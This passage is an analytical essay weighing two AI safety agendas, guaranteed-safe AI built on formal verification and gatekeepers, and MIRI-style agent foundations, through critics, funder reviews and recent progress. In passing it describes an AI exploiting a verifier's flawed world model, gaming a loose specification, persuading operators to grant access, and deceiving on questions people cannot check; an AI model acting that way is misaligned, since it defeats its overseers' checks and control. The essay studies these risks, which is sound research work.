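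The critics of 1979 were wrong that real systems could not be verified, but right that few people would use verification. A researcher who deferred to the first claim would have missed a chance to work on seL4, while one who ignored the critics altogether would probably have expected banks and airlines to run on verified software by 2000.

### From programs to advanced AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend these proofs to the whole technical environment of a powerful AI. Every program would carry a proof that it meets certain requirements, and processors wouldn't run a program without one. Drones and DNA synthesis machines wouldn't operate without a proof of safety. An AI could write both the code and the proof, but people would control the specification and the checker. A sound checker would reject any false proof, however clever the AI was.

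Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to verify a large neural network directly, because its inner workings look too messy. Instead, AI would learn from data in the usual way, and then researchers or other AI systems would turn what it had learned into ordinary code that people could verify. One route to this code relies on mechanistic interpretability and would require nearly complete reverse-engineering of the network, which Google DeepMind's team has stopped pursuing. On the other route, an AI would write the code itself. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this might require human-level AI, which some researchers think would be too late.

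"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues for the claim in its title using Gödel's completeness theorem. By this theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of the assumptions, where a model is any situation that fits them. The paper concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find it. But the theorem only implies that the property fails in some situation that fits the assumptions, which needn't be the actual world. A system can be safe because of facts that the assumptions leave out. The argument gives a good reason to want proofs where attackers are clever, but it doesn't show that every other approach will fail.

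*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a broader proposal, in which the AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands, as long as a verifier can check the AI or its proposed actions against a world model and a safety specification. It also accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm when a complete proof isn't possible.

The paper grades world models from 0 to 5. At level 1 the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, at level 3 human experts have fully audited it, and at level 4 someone has proved that it agrees with the laws of physics. It grades specifications from 0 to 7. Level 3 covers limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally, such as a robot not hitting anything, and level 7 would capture everything people might want in every situation. Engineers already write specifications for robots and medical devices, but nobody has a formal definition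 of "harmful advice" that a chatbot's maker could use, and the paper acknowledges that writing one would be hard.

### The problem of modelling the world

Andrew Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the worst dangers from AI arise in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software wouldn't fail because of certain internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by the estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

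Dickson thinks biology is much harder to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict what it does inside a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. When scientists at Google and elsewhere mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even with a perfect model, a buyer would still need to know that the machine in front of them matched the one in the proof and had no hidden defect or back door.

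One reply to Dickson was that he had chosen an unnecessarily hard version of the problem. A DNA synthesiser could carry a proof that it will never produce any sequence on a list of known pathogens. That only requires comparing sequences, so someone could plausibly prove it with existing methods. The narrower proof is useful, but it gives no protection against new pathogens, which people worry advanced AI might design.

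Omohundro answered Dickson in 2024. He argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has reliable models of its subject. He also argued that people don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. His priority was infrastructure, meaning software without security holes, sound cryptography, and hardware that limits what an AI can do.

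The point about design is strong, and seL4 supports it, because its developers wrote the kernel with the proof in mind. The point about physics is weaker, because knowing the basic laws doesn't make it feasible to calculate what follows from them. Another participant in the exchange noted that engineers usually depend on measurements of their materials, and couldn't have predicted how water freezes from particle physics alone. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a different worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physics next changes. That seems a smaller problem, because new physics would probably matter only in extreme conditions, whereas nobody can model a human body even with the physics we have.

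It is also easier to protect a system from outside interference than to ensure that it does no harm elsewhere. A programmer can specify that no one without a password may read a file. It is much harder to specify that a program will never send a harmless-looking series of requests that crashes an old, remote database. The proof would need a description of that database, including its undiscovered bugs. Omohundro's infrastructure plan mostly avoids this difficulty, but he accepted that an AI hiding outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem.

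### Moved or solved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular automated testing tool, so he isn't hostile to formal methods. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current tools to verify usefully. His better-known point is that anyone who proves an AI is safe according to a world model still has to convince everyone that the world model is accurate. He thinks the proof just moves the problem, and he would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

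*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* had already responded to this kind of objection by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that people can examine them. Moving a problem can be worthwhile if it becomes easier. The seL4 team replaced the question of whether 8,700 lines of C were right with the question of whether 4,900 lines of specification were right, and produced a much more secure kernel. But the kernel's specification describes the behaviour of a computer. A specification for a powerful AI's effects on society might be harder to judge than the AI's behaviour.

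The paper also points out that many of the most worrying scenarios for losing control of AI involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require an accurate world model. If such an AI is possible, it argues, then so is an accurate enough world model. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI can cause a disaster by being right about one plan, while a verifier has to be right about every plan it approves. The AI's world model might also be spread across a neural network that nobody can read.

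How accurate would the model have to be? Suppose it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step of a plan with n steps. According to the paper, a plan that passes verification will then be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000 and the plan has 10,000 steps, this guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. For a 99% guarantee, ε has to be about one in a million. ε depends on how the world behaves, so researchers can't prove its value and have to estimate it from observations. Those observations may be a poor guide when an AI searches through millions of plans for one the verifier will accept, since some plans will pass only because the model is wrong about them.

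The paper's best answer is to make the model less specific where knowledge is poor. The model could include a range of things a person might do, and the plan would have to be safe in every case. That makes errors less likely, but the verifier will also reject more plans. If the model allows for people doing almost anything, hardly any useful action will pass.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The objection that proofs take too much work has become much weaker, because AI can now write many of them. In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, published *A benchmark for vericoding*, a collection of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, an AI model had to write a program and a proof that a checker would accept. Models available at the time succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant.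 These rates aren't directly comparable, because the problems differed between languages and Dafny automates more of the proving. On the easier task of completing the proof of an existing Dafny program, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

The benchmark's problems are mostly short, and each comes with its specification already written. If an AI did 82% of the proof work on a kernel like seL4, people would still have to do about two of the original 11 person-years, and probably more, since the AI would leave the hardest parts. Even so, AI systems now do a good deal of automatic verification, which De Millo and colleagues thought was out of the question.

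Progress in mathematics was even faster. Tegmark and Omohundro reported in 2023 that one AI system could prove 82.6% of the theorems in the large Metamath collection, compared with 56.5% for a 2020 system. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs checked in Lean. By late 2026 AI systems had produced machine-checked proofs of major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Omohundro had told Dickson in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, a forecast that was correct and, if anything, too cautious.

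These proofs are good evidence that an AI can find a long argument when someone has stated the goal precisely, but much weaker evidence that it can help state the goal. Mathematicians had already agreed on what the theorems said, sometimes for half a century, whereas there is no agreed formal statement of what a safe AI may do to the world.

ARIA, the British research agency, has changed its programme on guaranteed-safe AI because of this progress. The programme originally included a track to train specialised AI systems to use its mathematical tools, but in November 2025 its director, David Dalrymple, cancelled the track's main phase. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes him as saying that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have most of the abilities he had planned to pay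 for. The £18 million set aside for the track went to the tools instead.

Rapid progress also damaged the programme's theory of impact. Dalrymple had hoped to show that powerful AI could be useful behind a "gatekeeper", a system that would let through only actions with a safety guarantee. Governments might then have agreed to deploy such AI only behind a gatekeeper. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, wrote in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was now less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that AI progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity the priority. One of Dalrymple's suggested targets was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems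 and air traffic control.

ARIA moved away from the part of the agenda that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds criticised most and towards the part that CompCert and seL4 had already shown could work. It gave timing and politics as its reasons, without saying that the critics had persuaded it, and it still hopes to model some physical systems later. But ARIA had strong reasons to believe in the original plan, and it decided that the plan was no longer the best use of the money. As with DeepMind's verdict on sparse autoencoders, this makes its judgment more informative than the same judgment from a rival.

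The change also makes the agenda's benefits smaller and more plausible. Verified firewalls and operating systems would make it harder for an AI, or a person using one, to break into critical systems. They wouldn't stop an AI from persuading an operator to give it access, or from doing harm through actions the software permits.

### Cheap proofs of the wrong thing

A researcher who hears that formal verification won't work should ask whether the speaker means that the proofs would take too much labor or that they would prove the wrong thing. The first objection is now much weaker for ordinary software, and anyone who formed that opinion before 2025 should recheck the evidence. If AI reduced the labor of proof a hundredfold, the 12,000 person-years for a system of 10 million lines would fall to about 120, which a large company could afford.

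Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with the second objection, and may make it more pressing. A person who spends a year proving that a program works will often notice that the specification is odd. An AI optimizing only to pass the checker could write a program that returns a + b when we asked for the larger number, and the checker would accept it if the specification allowed it. Dalrymple is right that it is harder to get a bad program past a proof checker than past a set of tests, because the program has to be correct in every case, but the proof shows only that the program meets the specification.

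Mistakes in specifications already cause many software accidents. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Verification can't prevent those accidents, because it only shows that two formal descriptions agree. Ammann accepts that as machines take over the proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases.

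AI can also suggest situations that a specification leaves out, or translate the specification back into plain English so that its writers can see what they asked for. An AI asked to list everything in the sky that might reflect radar would presumably have mentioned the moon. But nobody can check such a list for completeness the way a machine checks a proof, so the people using it would have to trust the AI that wrote it.

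## Agent foundations: judging an agenda with few tests

Agent foundations tries to define goals, beliefs and choices precisely, which would make it easier to specify what a powerful AI may do. Most of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, which made the agenda its main focus in 2013. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the aim as knowing how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations their programmers never imagined.

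### Prices for unproved theorems

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published one of the agenda's best-known results, logical induction, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, however long the proof is. For example, a certain digit of π may be too far along for any computer to reach. The theory gives the claim that this digit is a 7 a probability of either 1 or 0, because mathematics already determines the answer, but a sensible reasoner who can't calculate the digit would say 10%. An AI has the same problem when it needs to predict the behavior of a program it can't run first, such as a modified version of itself.

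Garrabrant and his colleagues treated probabilities as prices in an imaginary market:

- Each day, a program called the market maker sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, so the price works as a probability.
- Another program keeps proving theorems and adds them to a public list.
- Traders, which are also programs, buy and sell shares. Their computing time can grow with the number of days, but only at a polynomial rate, such as the square or the cube.
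- A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much it could ever lose but no limit to how much it could win. Its holdings are worth whatever the theorems proved so far still allow.

The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind can exploit them. Suppose shares in "this digit is a 7" sell for 20 cents on each of 1,000 digits too hard to calculate in time. A trader who sells one share in each takes in $200 and pays out about $100. Unless some quick trader can find a pattern in the digits, the price has to approach 10 cents to stop traders from doing this forever.

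The main theorem is that a computer program can produce such prices. Each day the program combines a growing list of traders, with a budget for each, into one big trader. It then looks for prices at which the big trader can make at most a tiny profit, however the unproved statements turn out. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must change smoothly as prices change. Over time, the market comes to give some theorems high prices long before anyone could finish proving them.

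The program is far too slow to use, and the theorem doesn't limit how long the market takes to become accurate about any particular statement. The work's value for safety would have to come from defining good reasoning under limited time, so that people designing or studying an AI could compare the AI with the definition. Anyone with the training can check the proof, but it doesn't show whether the definition will help anybody build a safe AI.

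### A funder's review

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, tried to answer that question in 2016. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all from agent foundations. Each of the four written papers went for review to two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) and to one or two outside reviewers, drawn from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

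They tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research they might fund. They also thought MIRI had made limited progress. Most of the papers seemed technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and total output was about what they would expect from an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student in one to three years. Some advisers still thought a version of the research could be very valuable if someone did it well. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

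MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, their disappointment had a likelihood ratio near 1 and gave the funder almost no evidence either way. But the reviewers disagreed about one paper, and the outside reviewer of another thought it was impressive work that few computer scientists could do. These varied responses make the reviewers' judgment of the mathematics harder to dismiss, but are weaker support for their judgment of its usefulness.

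The advisers agreed most strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years of 2016, or by 2036. The median date for AGI in the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders was 2033, so the claim the advisers held most firmly now seems the part of their verdict most likely to apply.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, though it declined to give $1.5 million a year for two years. To explain the grant, it cited its own uncertainty, the small number of people working on AI risk, and the value of having researchers who thought differently. So it treated the agenda as worth pursuing without believing it would work.

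The review had a serious gap because no outside reviewer saw logical induction, one of the five results. MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Later, a leading machine-learning researcher reviewed it very favourably. In 2017 the funder gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). At $1.25 million a year, that was close to the amount it had declined to give a year earlier. Its advisers mostly remained sceptical, but the favourable review had made the funder less sure that they were right.

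### Dewey's 10%

Dewey published his own reasons for doubt in 2017. He gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if it matured and people did little other alignment work. His estimate fell to about 10% once he allowed for other approaches that might make the research unnecessary.

Dewey couldn't find a case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The best-known description is AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker kind of usefulness. He thought that if the theory was going to apply to advanced AI, some early results should already apply to existing systems.

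Dewey also expected more AI researchers to support the agenda if it was promising. He took seriously the possibility that they were ignoring it for social reasons, because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unusual style. He believed something similar had happened with MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered an important advance even though few philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers who had studied that work closely thought highly of it, while most of the AI researchers who had looked closely at MIRI's papers on agent design did not think highly of them. Looking at the opinions of people who have studied an idea closely is a sensible way to test whether experts are neglecting it or rejecting it, although Dewey was relying on very few people in both cases.

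Finally, he thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. So far, AI has developed more as he expected than as MIRI hoped. Today's leading models learn from human writing and feedback, not from a theory of reasoning written down by their designers. But companies also reward models for correct final answers, which doesn't ensure that people would approve of the reasoning.

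Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, replied that basic theory shows people which tools suit a problem. His example was a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C would mark the end of a piece of text. It seemed minor, but it was still causing security holes decades later. He worried that small early mistakes in designing an AI could make it extremely hard to align. The comparison fits a neural network less well than a system that people design part by part, because training determines most of a network's details.

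Dewey gave MIRI's own optimism a lot of weight. He thought 1% was too low a chance that its researchers were closer to the truth than he was. He wanted the agenda to get enough funding to show whether he had underestimated it, and thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. His 10% is twice the 5% that made the neglected agenda the better choice in the earlier example, though that example assumed a small team could make quick progress.

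### Why MIRI moved on

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that a mostly secret programme, separate from agent foundations, had "largely failed". People who doubt agent foundations tend to remember that phrase, and often mention that MIRI itself gave up. The programme had begun in 2017 and looked for a new way to build AI that wouldn't depend on today's training methods. Soares didn't know whether to blame the theory, the difficulty of the subject or MIRI's own execution. Agent foundations research continued, and MIRI counted two new theories from that research among the most interesting work it had published that year.

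In January 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and was surprised by how seriously the public and politicians were taking the danger (MIRI, 2024). In June, it announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team, praising the team's work but saying that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such research producing significant results soon enough (MIRI, 2024). In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher had expected AGI in nine years.

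MIRI's verdict is mainly that agent foundations won't succeed in time, so its effect depends on how much time a researcher expects to have. Suppose someone gives the agenda a 30% chance of succeeding if there is enough time and a 50% chance of there being enough time, or 15% overall. If MIRI's announcement lowers the second estimate to 20%, the overall chance drops to 6%. A long international pause in AI development, which MIRI now campaigns for, could raise the overall chance to nearly 30%. One reader therefore asked why MIRI wouldn't keep supporting the research, since the point of a pause is to use the extra time.

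Part of the answer is that MIRI's two leading thinkers had also lost confidence in the people doing the work. According to a footnote in the January announcement, Soares and Yudkowsky believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and would rather find a way to make people smarter first. If they are right, the 30% is also too high, and a pause would help much less unless people also used it to make themselves smarter.

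MIRI's verdict is more credible than a rival's would be, because MIRI was giving up its own agenda. However, its leaders were also pessimistic about nearly every other alignment proposal, so their judgment does little to help a researcher choose between agent foundations and interpretability. But in 2025 a MIRI employee, speaking personally, defended the research, saying the Agent Foundations team had been a "slam dunk at the time" and that its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

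A commenter on the January announcement made a stronger objection, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the core problem and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. If the comparison holds, their failures are weaker evidence that the problem is hopeless, though they don't show that different assumptions would work.

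MIRI's decision can also seem like stronger evidence than it is. An alignment researcher whom MIRI had supported thinks many people took its retreat to mean that any similar approach was doomed. If so, surveying those people would mostly count MIRI's opinion again.

### Easy problems and hard ones

John Wentworth blames the field rather than the agenda. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. He thinks they choose problems they can make progress on, even if solving those problems wouldn't prevent a disaster.

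Selection is enough to produce this pattern. In his example, Alice works on how to make an AI reveal what it knows. After a few months she realises she is getting nowhere and moves into policy. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, gets some small results and stays, with his funder's approval. Suppose 100 newcomers split equally between hard and easy problems, and each year 80% of those on hard problems leave, compared with 20% of those on easy ones. After two years, 2 people are working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. In a poll of the field, about 94% of respondents would then be working on easy problems, though nobody had shown that those problems mattered more.

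Wentworth also thinks newcomers turn away from hard problems within seconds of seeing no way to begin, and justify this later. He would recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc and give them a community mostly separate from the existing field.

Wentworth acknowledges that the selection argument works whether or not the easy problems are the right ones. He assumes they are mostly wrong and cites other essays for the reasons. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* called much of the supposed drift sensible prioritisation and said that Wentworth was mistaken about the technical backgrounds of MATS scholars. Wentworth's claim about other researchers' thinking is especially hard to test because he expects them to deny it.

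Leo Gao, one of the commenters, compared Wentworth to the language experts who for years dismissed neural networks as learning only the surface of language and making no progress towards real understanding. According to a reply under *The Field of AI Alignment*, the capabilities researchers' most important papers also went almost unnoticed at first. Gao's comparison is a good warning against dismissing work because it looks shallow. But people who scaled up neural networks could watch their prediction errors fall, and alignment researchers have no comparable number. Wentworth conceded that interpretability might be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

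### The agenda in 2026

After leaving MIRI, the Agent Foundations team planned to continue as independent researchers, and others have built new institutions. Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, scheduled a five-day conference for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series according to its *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*. Iliad expected 150 to 200 people at a broader conference in August. It also runs courses and a three-month fellowship in London, where agent foundations is one of several topics. Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, has a grant from ARIA, the British agency behind the guaranteed-safe AI programme. Matt Dellago and others are starting AIXI Labs to develop safety methods from the theory Dewey thought had been of little practical use.

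The British government's biggest alignment fund is a less certain source of support. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. Only about one application in 13 succeeded, so a rejection would be weak evidence against an agenda. The institute had planned another round for the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

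One recent theorem comes closer than logical induction to passing Dewey's test. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proved that an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of long, multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. The proof includes a way to recover that model from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. The agent must choose between two goals for the next 100 presses: that the door opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. As r increases, a competent agent will switch from the second goal to the first when r reaches about 70, which reveals the probability it is acting on.

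The theorem supports one claim in the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, that an AI able to carry out complicated plans must have a good world model. It also suggests a way to extract that model without inspecting the network's internals. But it assumes that the agent sees the complete state of a fairly simple environment, and real AI systems don't. A Dovetail fellow has been working on extending results of this kind. The theorem also doesn't show how to give an agent the right goals.

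AI systems that prove theorems should speed up this sort of research. In logical induction, a researcher could now give an AI the definition of exploitation and ask whether unexploitable prices exist. Finding that definition was a different kind of problem, but AI could help there too by testing candidates faster. Suppose only one candidate definition in 100 is any good, and it takes a month to work out what follows from each. Trying all 100 would take about eight years, or a little over three months if an AI did each in a day. Someone would still have to recognise the good definition. The speedup would weaken MIRI's main reason for leaving, although AI also speeds up the development of more powerful AI and so may shorten the time available.

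### Who can tell good conceptual work from bad?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why good research may be hard to recognise. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test, so anyone can see whether it worked. In most sciences, people judge research by experiments and predictions. Carlsmith groups mathematics with the sciences because mathematicians can reliably check proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. His main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where he thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement than in the sciences.

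Agent foundations research usually involves both mathematics and conceptual work. Logical induction is a theorem, which mathematicians can evaluate. The claim that its traders capture what we mean by good reasoning is conceptual, and so is the claim that future AI will resemble anything in the theory. An agenda can therefore produce many correct proofs and still be on the wrong track. Critics of agent foundations worry about this, and a comment under *The Field of AI Alignment* describes the danger as "a bunch of cool math" with no indication that it is leading towards anything useful.

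Weak feedback also makes critics less reliable. Suppose critics reject 90% of the conceptual agendas that would fail and 80% of those that would work. Their rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.89, so it lowers a 20% estimate of success only to about 18%. If supporters endorse 90% of the agendas that would work and 80% of those that would fail, their endorsement raises the estimate back to 20%. Someone who hears from both groups learns nothing from their verdicts, so the starting estimate matters more than it does for interpretability. Dewey's failure to find a successful precedent is relevant to that estimate, although few people had tried.

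Carlsmith hopes AI can help. He would first automate the empirical part of alignment research, where people can check the results, and then use it to study when AI systems give trustworthy answers to questions people can't check. For example, researchers could test whether a model that is honest about easy questions stays honest about harder ones whose answers they know but withhold from it. They would still need some trust that its honesty extends to questions like "is this the right definition of agency?" A deceptive AI could also behave well on the questions they can check.

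Agent foundations researchers can get some feedback sooner by choosing questions they can test on existing models. For example, Wentworth studies whether different minds tend to divide the world into the same natural concepts. Researchers can compare the concepts inside different neural networks, and some commenters think the similarities found so far support him. Another commenter replied that Wentworth's safety plan requires much more than shared concepts, because an advanced AI would have to use them in a form that lets people find its goals and change them. A theory can pass the test on existing networks and still fail at the step that matters for safety, but failing that test would still be informative.

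### Breakthroughs without a plan

Some supporters reject the demand for a theory of impact. A commenter on DeepMind's December 2025 post about pragmatic interpretability argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of impact in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out their theories.

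Like the lists of vindicated outsiders, these examples leave out the failures. Suppose 1,000 research programmes produce 10 breakthroughs, and 9 of the 10 had no foreseeable theory of impact. If 891 of the 990 dead ends had none either, then 1% of the programmes without a theory succeeded, the same as for programmes in general. Lacking a theory would then be no evidence for or against a programme. It would favour a programme only if dead ends were more likely than breakthroughs to have a theory. That might be true if modest, practical projects are easy to justify and rarely transform anything, but nobody has counted how many dead ends and breakthroughs had one.

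Many important discoveries also had an obvious use. Warren and Marshall knew that if bacteria caused ulcers, doctors might cure ulcers with antibiotics. Claude Shannon, whose work Soares named as an example of useful basic theory, developed the mathematics of communication while working for a telephone company. Someone replied to the comment that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements anyway.

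Even if the historical claim is right, Newton's work counts as a breakthrough whatever people later used it for, and it didn't have a deadline. Agent foundations could transform mathematics or philosophy and still not make AI safe, or not in time. Another reply pointed out that open-ended curiosity had driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. A deeper theory of intelligence might help people build powerful systems before it helps them control those systems.

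The argument does identify a drawback of judging every proposal by its expected use. AISI assessed applications for "actionability" and helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their theory of change. That is a reasonable way to spend public money on an urgent problem, but it will tend to exclude people who can't yet say where their ideas lead. A funder who wanted to include a few of these people could ask for something easier to judge, such as a question they expect to answer within two years and a result that would make them stop.
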